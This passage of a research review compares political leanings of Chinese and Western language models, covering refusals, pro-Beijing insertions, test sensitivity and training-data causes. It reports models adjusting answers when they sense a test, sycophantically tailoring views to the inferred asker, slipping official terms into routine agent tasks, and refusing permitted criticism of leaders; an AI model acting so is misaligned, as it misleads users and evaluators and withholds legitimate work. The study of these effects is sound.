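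All the models that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Ozerov also measured the content of answers, and found that most models, Chinese and American, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The effect was much larger in the Chinese models. Answers in simplified Chinese were also slightly more pro-China than those in traditional Chinese.

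Percentages from paired comparisons can make the effect of language on American models look larger than it is. In research reported by Fortune (2026), the answer in Chinese was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than the answer in English in 88 per cent of cases for Claude Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o. These figures don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were, so a slight but consistent difference could produce them.

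*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that questions in English, French and Japanese produced nearly the same results as questions in Mandarin. The three chatbots tested mostly refused to answer or followed the official line whatever the language, which left little room for a difference to appear.

Ozerov suspected that a model infers from the language what sort of answer the user expects. To test this, he added a system prompt saying that a company in a particular country was using the model. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was said to be in mainland China than when it was said to be in the United States, and specifying an American company generally lowered the lean. These results fit his explanation, and they suggest that a score measured without a stated location may not apply when an American firm uses the same model.

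The results also changed, sometimes substantially, when Ozerov forced the models to answer yes or no. The models showed much more awareness of being tested and reasoned about which answer the questioner expected. The difference between simplified and traditional Chinese had also been much stronger in an earlier multiple-choice version. A Chinese model's answer to a forced-choice question about China may therefore partly reflect a guess about the test's purpose.

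A less test-like setting seems to have the opposite effect. Ozerov ran Chinese models inside two programs for coding agents, which let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The models typically refused less, endorsed official positions less and showed a weaker overall lean. But in some routine tasks that asked for no opinion, models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

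### Sensitive questions about other countries

CEIAS tested whether Chinese models give the official Chinese line when asked about other places. In April 2026, it asked four models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. The subjects ranged from food and geography to elections, political opposition and surveillance. Claude then scored how far material about China had displaced the answer, from 0 (no unnecessary mention of China) to 3 (almost nothing about the place in question). A score of 2 or 3 counted as a significant insertion.

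One example is Kimi's answer to a question about Australia's view of the international order. It began with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi's slogans.

The table gives the percentage of answers with a significant insertion. The last column covers the 40 questions about Taiwan itself, which CEIAS analysed separately.

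| Model | Ten most affected topics, English | Same topics, Mandarin | Other countries' policy on Taiwan, English | Questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 | 75 | 88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 | 42 | 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 14 | 14 | 86 | 98 |

Qwen rarely brought China into other subjects but almost always did so for Taiwan. Asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. If the ten topics include policy on Taiwan, as they seem to, that topic accounts for well over half of Qwen's 14 per cent in English and about half of GLM's 8 per cent. So in English, mainly Kimi and DeepSeek answered questions about other countries' domestic politics with Chinese doctrine.

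CEIAS flagged 551 of the 5,760 answers to English questions that were not about Taiwan, just under 10 per cent. Subjects such as food, geography and education caused no problems in any model. The country also made little difference, and CEIAS concludes that the topic triggers the response, whether or not the country is friendly to China. Aleph Alpha's results look similar. The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions that did not concern China, but Qwen 3.6 ended an answer about censorship in the United States by defending China's approach to the internet.

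CEIAS included no Western models, asked each model each question only once per language, and used OpenRouter, where hosting companies may add their own instructions. The lack of Western models matters most for the Mandarin results, because Huang and colleagues also found signs of Chinese propaganda in an American model's simplified Chinese answers. They found almost none in its English answers, so Western models would be unlikely to match Kimi's 41 per cent.

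These results suggest that Chinese and Western models can also differ on questions that are not specific to China but are close to a subject on which Beijing has a position. A question about human rights in Estonia fits this description, unlike one about taxes.

### What a political coordinate leaves out

None of this can appear in a Political Compass score, because the test never mentions China. Adding questions about China would not solve the problem, because a refusal has no position on the scale. Suppose a China questionnaire is scored from -1 (critical of Beijing) to +1 (supportive), and a model refuses two-thirds of the questions and gives pro-Beijing answers to the rest. If the researcher replaces the refusals with random answers, the model will score about 0.33. Another model that answers everything, supporting Beijing two-thirds of the time and criticising it otherwise, will also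 score 0.33. If the researcher excludes the refusals instead, the first model will get the most pro-Beijing score possible, based on only a third of the questions.

If a model answered every added question, it would be easier to score, but its score would be no easier to interpret. Suppose the social axis had ten more statements, all about China, and kept the same range. Fully reversing one answer would move the score by about 0.38 points on average instead of 0.47. Complete disagreement about China could separate two models by up to 3.8 points, and the one that sided with Beijing would look more authoritarian. But stricter answers about sex, religion and the family could move a score just as far, and nobody could tell from the score alone which had caused the difference.

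## Experiments on the tests themselves

A political score depends on both the model and how the researcher asks the questions. To measure the effect of the questioning, some researchers keep the model the same and change the test. They vary how strictly they demand an answer, reword the question, reorder the options, or tell the model who is asking.

### Pressure, wording and free text

Röttger and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments of this kind, on ten models, none of them Chinese. Only three of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had checked robustness in any way other than repeating the same prompt.

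Röttger and colleagues first tested the effect of pressing a model to choose. This raised the share of statements to which GPT-3.5 gave usable answers from no more than a handful to at least 80 per cent. They argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it takes under pressure can't count as its default position. A forced answer still shows what an insistent user would get.

They then kept the pressure constant and changed only the opening question, using ten nearly synonymous wordings. Mistral scored -3.6 on the economic axis and -5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective" on the statements, but -6.0 and -3.5 when asked how it "perceives" them. GPT-3.5 moved from -1.5 and -1.9 to -3.2 and -4.4 between its two most distant wordings. Each of these shifts is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. On the economic axis,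 they are also two to three times the gap of about 0.7 points between the Chinese and Western averages calculated earlier. These shifts are extremes, so a typical rewording would matter less, and both models stayed in the left-libertarian region throughout. But GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14.

In the last experiment, the models wrote blog posts and opinion pieces instead of choosing an option. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any statement. Röttger and colleagues describe this as a shift towards right-wing and libertarian answers, since about two-thirds of the economic changes went from left to right and most of the social ones went from authoritarian to libertarian.

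That shift may have occurred only because the change in format made the models more inclined to disagree with any statement, whatever its politics. A left-leaning model will have agreed mostly with left-wing economic statements, so if it disagrees more with everything, it loses mostly left-wing answers. On the social axis, agreement is usually the authoritarian answer, so more disagreement looks libertarian.

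Later work confirms that wording matters. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the statements themselves by machine-translating them from English into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62. Four of their five models scored 0.9 to 2.5 points further right on the economic axis with the reworded statements. They collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so wording may not account for all of the shift. The answers to the two versions still had a correlation of 0.92, so fairly small changes in individual answers can add up to a large change in the score.

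Other results suggest that scores are more stable in larger and newer models. Debevc and colleagues found that the language of the prompt, one of its most influential features, typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. That is well below the extremes from 2024, but about as large as the gap between the Chinese and Western averages. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tried four orders of the answer options and reported "sensitivity" in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and "robustness" in those with 70 billion or more.

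### Who the model thinks is asking

Even when a test's wording is fixed, it hints at who is asking, because few people other than researchers ask a chatbot numbered survey questions. This matters if models are sycophantic, meaning they tend to give the answer they infer the asker expects. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested whether this affects political scores, using six models questioned in April 2026. Only one of them, DeepSeek-R1, is Chinese.

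The experiment used the Political Compass, a quiz from the Pew Research Center and 500 Pew survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. The questions and options stayed the same, but some prompts opened with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 per cent of the survey questions. This fell to 14 to 43 per cent when the prompt said the asker was a conservative Republican, and rose to 85 to 93 per cent when it said the asker was a progressive Democrat.

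The Political Compass answers changed in the same way. Törnberg and Schimmel scored them on a single scale of their own, from -2 (left) to +2 (right). When the asker was conservative, five of the six models crossed the midpoint, including DeepSeek-R1, which went from -1.26 to +0.73. GPT-4o moved from -1.12 to -0.50 and stayed on the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan survey questions and asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the asker was not identified, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a progressive asker and 19 per cent for a conservative one. In a separate test, they asked the models to describe the likely asker. Of 353 descriptions, 94 per cent named a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91 per cent mentioned the multiple-choice format as the clue.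 Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models usually score as left-wing partly because they adapt their answers to this imagined researcher.

Their own follow-up experiment gives reason to doubt the last step. They repeated the 30 questions with three askers who had no stated politics. The table shows the distance between each model's answers and Democrats' answers, where 0 means no difference.

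| Model | No asker named | Progressive Democrat | Conservative Republican | Ordinary American | Civics student | Retiree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
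| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The results give little support to the theory that the left-wing lean came mainly from the idea that an academic was asking. Answers to a retiree with a survey from the post were on average only 0.03 further from the Democrats', compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 fits the theory best, with a shift of more than 0.1 for both the retiree and the ordinary American. DeepSeek-R1 moved slightly closer to the Democrats for all three askers. In the descriptions of the imagined asker, that person was also almost exactly in the political centre, at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

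Another possible explanation for the large effect of the conservative asker is that "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for some of the shift, but argue that it isn't the main cause because the models that started furthest to the left shifted the most to the right (a correlation of 0.80). With six models, that correlation has a p-value of about 0.06, and it is partly arithmetic because the shift is calculated from the starting score. The experiment does show that one sentence about the asker can outweigh a model's usual lean.

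### Agreement, disagreement and content-blind answers

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, a habit known as acquiescence. Models may do the same. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that turning questions into a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. If models do tend to agree, one might score as left-wing just by agreeing with everything.

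Törnberg and Schimmel classified the 62 statements of the Political Compass by hand. Agreement is the right-wing or authoritarian answer on 36 of them ("The rich are too highly taxed") and the left-wing or libertarian answer on 20 ("All authority should be questioned"). They treated the other six, including one on astrology, as non-political. On their scale, "agree" counts as +1 for the 36 statements, -1 for the 20 and 0 for the six. A model that agrees with everything therefore scores

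(36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26

This is right of the midpoint, while the six models scored between -1.23 and -0.42 in the first round of the experiment. Agreement alone can't explain those scores. If the models have a habit of agreeing, it has made them look less left-wing than they otherwise would.

Giving the same answer to every statement distorts the social score more than the economic score. Debevc and colleagues found that agreement counts in one direction on nine of the 18 economic statements and in the other direction on nine, so a constant answer roughly cancels out. The 43 social statements split 31 to 12. The researchers report that a model that always chooses the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. The size of the social score fits the weights, but the sign appears to be wrong. Most of the social statements favour things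 such as the death penalty, spanking and obedience, so rejecting them is the libertarian answer and the score should be about -4.4.

The 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested averaged -4.3 on the social axis, so a program that rejected every statement would look about as libertarian as a typical chatbot. Its economic score would be 0, compared with the models' left-wing average of -3.7.

Debevc and colleagues designed their experiment to separate answers that depend on the statement from those that don't. They presented the answer options in four versions, varying their order and the keys (such as the letters A to D) that the model returns.

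| Version | Option listed first | Option with key A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Options reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Keys reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

A model that always chooses the first option, or always returns A, gives "strongly disagree" in two versions and "strongly agree" in the other two. Its average score is therefore at the centre of the chart, like that of a model that answers at random. This design does not catch a model that always picks the words "strongly disagree", wherever they appear.

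Debevc and colleagues also used a measure that deals with that case. For each statement, they checked whether the model's most probable answer was on the left-wing or libertarian side. On the social axis, they calculated the share of libertarian answers separately for statements where agreement is libertarian and statements where it is authoritarian, then averaged the two shares. A model that always disagrees gets 0 on the first group and 1 on the second, so its average is 0.50, the same as for random answers. The table gives the results for models without an assigned political role.

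| Model | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The smallest Gemma model's answers seem unrelated to the content of the statements. In both families, the left-libertarian lean becomes more consistent as model size increases. A constant answer or a preference for one position cannot produce a value above 0.50, so the larger models' lean depends on the content of the statements. Even the largest models, however, give right-wing answers to about three in ten economic statements.

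A model's country of origin makes little visible difference here. Google's and Alibaba's models of similar size are never more than 0.04 apart on either axis, whereas the largest and smallest models within a family are 0.12 to 0.21 apart. This is the best-controlled comparison available of an American and a Chinese developer on the Political Compass, although one model family from each country can't represent all of that country's models.

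### Whether comparisons between models survive

A researcher could accept all these problems and reply that they affect every model, so that differences between models remain valid even if the coordinates themselves mean little. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. The reply is correct under one condition, which is easiest to see by splitting a score into three parts:

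score(m, t) = p(m) + b(t) + r(m, t)

Here p(m) is the position of model m averaged over many versions of the test, b(t) is the shift that version t causes in every model, and r(m, t) is the reaction of model m beyond that common shift. The difference between models m and n on the same version is then

p(m) − p(n) + r(m, t) − r(n, t)

Comparing two models removes the common shift b(t), but it removes their individual reactions only if the two models react alike. A comparison between countries therefore depends on whether Chinese and Western models react alike to the format, the asker and the language.

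Some changes of format leave comparisons between models largely intact. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, the models' scores with the options in normal and reversed order had a correlation of 0.93. When the models answered in free text, the correlation was 0.73, so models with similar scores could swap ranks. Debevc and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In free-text answers, it moved the social score of every Gemma and Qwen version towards the authoritarian side, but the shift ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 points and could easily change the order of two models.

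Debevc and colleagues also removed the randomness from the models' answers by making them always give the most probable one. Qwen's social scores then became much more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, while Gemma's changed little. Qwen 3 can also reason at length before it answers. When it did, its economic score was 0.33 points further left than in ordinary chat and 1.9 points further left than the score from its answer probabilities alone, although the 1.9-point figure rests on only twelve matching prompts per model. If a study compared a reasoning Qwen with an American model that answered directly, a difference in their scores could come from the settings rather than the countries. A neutral option can have a similar effect if one model chooses it far more often than another, as Qwen3.6 did in the experiment by Bućan and colleagues.

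Models also differ in how strongly they react to the asker. On Törnberg and Schimmel's single-scale score, DeepSeek-R1 is 0.14 points to the left of GPT-4o when no asker is named, but 1.23 points to its right when the asker is conservative. However, GPT-5 reacted as strongly as DeepSeek on the 500 survey questions, and Törnberg and Schimmel describe both as reasoning models, so the cause may be the type of model rather than its origin. When Bućan and colleagues assigned political personas, Chinese models were likewise at both extremes. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) is better suited to comparing models by origin, since it includes four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash) alongside Western ones.

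American party labels may also be the wrong cue for a Chinese model. Ozerov found that some models gave answers more favourable to China when told that a company in mainland China was using them. Nobody has yet varied both the asker's party and the asker's country across a large set of Chinese and Western models.

The language of the test causes the most trouble for comparisons between models. In English, Levy Yeyati and colleagues place Qwen-2.5 1.4 points to the left of Mistral Large on the economic axis. In Spanish, Qwen is 0.3 points to the right, because Mistral's score moved left and Qwen's did not move. Bad translations are probably not the main cause of these shifts. When they replaced the official Spanish and French versions with new machine translations, twelve of the thirteen clearest shifts between languages kept their direction and remained robust. The exception was the Mistral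 shift described above, which became smaller, so that example is less certain.

Qwen's scores appeared not to vary with language, but this result also depended on how the model was tested. With the reworded statements, it scored 1.5 points further left and 1.3 points more libertarian in Spanish than in English. It also moved left in Spanish on the Political Coordinates Test from IDRlabs, and its scores differed between languages under four of five Argentine political personas.

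The effect of the test's language may also depend on the model's size. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), larger models showed significant differences between more pairs of languages. The effect also varies with the questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used statements from voting advice applications and found very few differences across five European languages.

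None of those experiments used Chinese, the language that matters most for comparing these two groups of models, so the relevant evidence comes from other designs. On the F-scale, switching from English to Mandarin affected the Chinese models no more than the Western ones. On Lim and Röttger's China-specific writing tasks, however, the gap between Chinese and American models more than doubled in Chinese.

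The tests therefore support relative comparisons for broad patterns and large gaps. Rewording and translation rarely move a model out of the left-libertarian region, so the finding that most Chinese and Western models share it doesn't depend on one version of the test. However, the result changes with who seems to be asking, and a single conservative preamble moved most models out of that region. Gaps of about a point are too small to rank models reliably, and the average gap between Chinese and Western models on generic questions is that small. On questions about China, the gap had the same direction in both languages, but its size varied.

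### Checks for a sound comparison

Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble real use, thorough checks of robustness, and claims limited to the setting tested. For a comparison between Chinese and Western models, the experiments point to more specific requirements:

- Put every question in at least ten wordings, and report the range of scores as well as the average. The statements themselves need rewording, not only the sentence that introduces them.
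- Rotate the order and the keys of the options. Score statements where agreement is left-wing separately from those where it is right-wing, or add negated versions. In an early study of GPT-3.5 that Röttger and colleagues review, the model looked much more centrist on a negated Political Compass.
- Vary the stated asker, and include a neutral one. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which studies answers about international conflicts, uses a neutral persona to separate a reaction to the user's nationality from a reaction to any persona at all. Here the askers should include people in China and in the United States.
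- Ask in English and Chinese, with at least two independent translations, and publish the scores for each language separately.
- Check the questions for loaded terms and built-in premises, both of which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) varies on purpose alongside the user's biography.
- Add free-text tasks to the multiple-choice questions, and have both a Chinese and a Western model label the texts, with people checking a sample on the most disputed subjects.
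- Count refusals and neutral answers as results of their own, and never replace them with random answers.
- Match the models by size, release date and reasoning mode, use the same randomness settings, and record the exact version and the company that hosts it.
- Include several developers from each country and treat the developer as the unit of analysis. A thousand repetitions of DeepSeek's answers give a precise score for DeepSeek but still amount to one Chinese company.
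- Calculate the gap between Chinese and Western models separately for each wording, asker and language, and test whether it changes. If it does, report the separate gaps, because their average may describe none of the conditions in which people use the models.

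## Evidence on where the leanings come from

A single cause is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The left-libertarian lean that the models share must come from something Chinese and Western developers both do or use, while the models' differences over China must have a cause that affects Chinese developers more than others.

### Base models and their tuned versions

If post-training creates the lean, a base model should lack it and its tuned version should have it. Rozado's base models did score near the centre, but he considered that result inconclusive. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, made the comparison more carefully, with four base models and seven tuned ones. They used 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. Each statement appeared in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political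 meaning, after each of ten openings. With three runs each, this gave 88,110 answers, most of them in free text, which a classifier labelled as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The score is

score = [(Aᵣ − Dᵣ) − (Aₗ − Dₗ)] / 2

Here Aᵣ and Dᵣ are the shares of right-wing statements that the model agrees and disagrees with, and Aₗ and Dₗ are the same for left-wing statements. The score runs from -1 (left) to 1 (right). For example, a model scores -0.4 if it agrees with 70 per cent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 per cent, and agrees with 30 per cent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60 per cent. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, so a habit of agreeing can't produce a left-wing result.

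The base models all scored around zero. In the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, the tuned versions were clearly further left.

A base model's score of zero is hard to interpret, because many of the base models' answers were off topic or too unclear to classify, which left wide margins of error. One Llama 2 base model scored as moderately left-wing when prompted for its opinion and strongly right-wing when prompted with "Please respond to the provided statement," so its average is weak evidence of its politics. Post-training may have created the lean, or it may have made the models consistent enough for a lean from the training text to show. Debevc and colleagues' results are compatible with the second possibility, since their smallest Gemma model answered at random and the lean appeared as model size increased.

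None of the 11 models is Chinese, so the study can't show that post-training has the same effect in both countries.

### Whether harmless and honest models must lean left

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean follows from what developers train for. Western developers commonly tune their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. For harmlessness, they train models against hate speech and discrimination, which fits the concerns with harm and fairness that liberals emphasise most. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which Western developers' guidelines don't tell models to honour. For honesty, developers train models to follow the best evidence, and people on the far right more often reject expert views on climate change and vaccines. Fulay and colleagues, whom Hagendorff cites, found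 that training for truthfulness increased left-leaning bias. He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

Hagendorff's article is a comment with no new data, and "must" is too strong. OpenAI tuned both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be safe and truthful, yet Faulborn and colleagues found GPT-3.5 well to the left and GPT-4 close to the centre. Training a model to be honest also can't determine its answers to most of the Political Compass, because no evidence can establish whether the rich pay too much tax. Hagendorff accepts that any definition of harm contains value judgements, so a developer could count contempt for religion or tradition as a harm and train against it. His argument therefore applies only to harmlessness as Western companies choose to define it.

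When each company counts once, the Chinese and Western averages on the Political Compass are the same. This suggests that the lean does not depend on leaving out loyalty and authority. If it did, Chinese models should lean less, because the 2023 rules oblige their developers to uphold patriotism and protect the state.

Chinese and Western tuning may have more in common than China's rules suggest. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes a set of 2,100 test questions that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published in 2024 to help developers meet the rules. Only 300 concern the overthrow of the state, damage to national security or image, and separatism. Another 540 are about discrimination, 420 about other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation, 300 about commercial offences and 140 about inaccurate content. A Western safety team would recognise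 most of these subjects. A Chinese developer that trains for this test will teach its model much of what Western developers teach, and will also teach it to protect the Chinese state.

The Chinese case therefore supports a weaker version of Hagendorff's argument, in which training against harm and discrimination contributes to the lean. It also suggests that a bias toward one state doesn't make a model more conservative on taxes or marriage.

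The Chinese test's categories of discrimination include ethnicity, faith, gender, age and health, but not sexual orientation, although a residual category could cover it. Yet the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. That view probably comes from the training text rather than from Chinese regulation.

### The politics of the training text

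Developers rarely publish their training data, but some datasets are open. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified the documents in several of them as left-leaning, right-leaning or not politically engaged. The table gives the percentages for four datasets, with the ratios calculated from them.

| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio |
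|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Text prediction | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| RefinedWeb | Text prediction | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.3 |
| SFT3 | Post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.3 |
| DPO3 | Post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.5 |

Across all the datasets in the study, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 3.16 to 1 on average. The imbalance appears in both pre-training and post-training data, so pre-training could introduce a lean that post-training then strengthens. But RefinedWeb supplied most of the training text for Falcon, whose base model scored around zero. A base model can evidently learn from left-leaning text without showing a clear lean in its answers.

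These figures only count documents. They don't show that removing the surplus of left-leaning text would move a model to the centre, and a few per cent of the documents may matter less than how the rest discuss everyday life. The datasets are also mainly English and don't show what Alibaba or DeepSeek trains its models on. Shared English text would explain why Chinese models resemble Americans more than they resemble Chinese people in value surveys, but the evidence for this explanation is circumstantial.

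### Chinese state media in everyone's training data

The evidence that text influences models' answers is much stronger for answers about China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this influence from Chinese newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots.

Researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for long passages with the same wording in CulturaX, an open dataset of web text that developers can use to train models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

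The researchers note that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison is uneven, because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's original pages. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in a similar way, the ratio fell to 12. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would keep most of the scripted text.

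OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave five of the companies' models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they did common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state media material was probably in their training data, though this doesn't show that it changed their political leanings.

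To test that step, researchers took the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose training data contained very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. After 64,000 articles, the answer from the model trained on scripted news was that China is not an autocracy, while the answer from the one trained on ordinary web pages was still that it is.

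This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the proposed explanations, because the copies of the model differed only in their training text. But the articles were added at the end of the model's training on text, when new material has the most influence, whereas in a commercial model's training data such articles are scattered through a far larger collection.

In the experiment, the scripted news changed answers in Chinese most, followed by Japanese and then Korean, whose writing overlaps less with Chinese. English answers also changed, but less. When answering in Chinese, a model seems to rely more on its Chinese training text, and American companies collect much of that text from the same web as Chinese companies do. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access, and censorship removes critical articles before anyone can collect them. An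 American model's answers in Chinese can therefore become more favourable to Beijing without any contact with a Chinese regulator.

To check this in a commercial model, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. One answer was translated so that both appeared in the same language and the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. Buyl and colleagues found that models rate almost everyone higher in Chinese, but general politeness in Chinese would have raised both figures.

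If state control of the media is responsible, other countries should show the same effect. Waight and colleagues tested 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably models described its government in the local language relative to English. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, so this correlation does not prove that media control is the cause, but it makes an explanation specific to Chinese less likely.

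The language of a question can also influence the answer by suggesting who is asking, as Ozerov's experiment with stated locations indicates. State media text may therefore explain only part of the difference between languages. Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on models has so far been unintentional, but they warn that governments now have a reason to produce text for models to learn from.

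### Tuning and filtering under Chinese rules

Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1's answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of prompts, in English as well as in Chinese. The Chinese web therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, since if it did, the two models should answer questions about China similarly when the language is the same.

*Cross-Model Audit*, on the study's companion website, extends this comparison to nine newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. It treats each model in each language as a player in a tournament, in which the answer more favourable to China wins, and estimates a strength λ for every player:

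probability that i beats j = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of an average player, which means it would win about 98 per cent of comparisons with one. The exact number is uncertain because the audit compared each model directly with only two others in the same language. The audit also left out questions that a model refused in either language, and V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent of the questions in at least one. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in the audit, and Ozerov's ranking suggests that its models lean more towards Beijing than most Chinese models.

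The V4 Pro results also show why comparing languages alone can mislead. *Model Audit* reports that the model's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one in only 59 per cent of cases. The gap was small because the English answers were already strongly favourable, with phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

Chinese rules give developers a reason to produce such answers and apply to both stages of training. According to Ito and Takaguchi's summary of the February 2024 technical requirements, a developer must reject a source of training text if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful, and may not use material that China blocks, which includes Wikipedia. The finished model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. Companies also have a commercial motive. Ito and Takaguchi report that shares in iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, fell by nearly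 10 per cent in October 2023 after its model described Mao Zedong as narrow-minded.

Comparing finished models can show that DeepSeek's differ from OpenAI's when the questions and language are the same, but not which step in their development caused the difference. DeepSeek may use more Chinese text, filter it more strictly, or employ people with different views to write its example answers. Pan and Xu give the same warning about their refusal rates, and it applies equally to Buyl and colleagues' claim that models reflect their creators' ideology.

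Refusals are especially poor evidence of Chinese regulation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that ten models tested for Meta's Oversight Board, nearly all of them American, refused 34 per cent of requests to criticise governments in countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 per cent for freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, in one case on the grounds that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. It refused the same number of requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. The model had apparently learned about restrictive laws and applied them to a user in Australia.

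### What remains when others retrain a Chinese model

Companies outside China often take an open Chinese model and train it further. If the new model still treats China the same way, the cause lies in the model's weights rather than in filters on the original developer's service. Ito and Takaguchi examined four models that Japanese companies had built from Alibaba's Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. They asked each model, in simplified Chinese, the 300 questions about the state, national security and separatism from the Chinese test set.

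The study measured only how often a model avoided a question. It cut off each answer at 100 tokens (short pieces of text) and used a program to search for phrases such as "sorry", "cannot answer" or "as an AI assistant". The Chinese models used such phrases in 40.7 per cent of answers, the Japanese ones in 11.7 per cent and Llama in 5.8 per cent.

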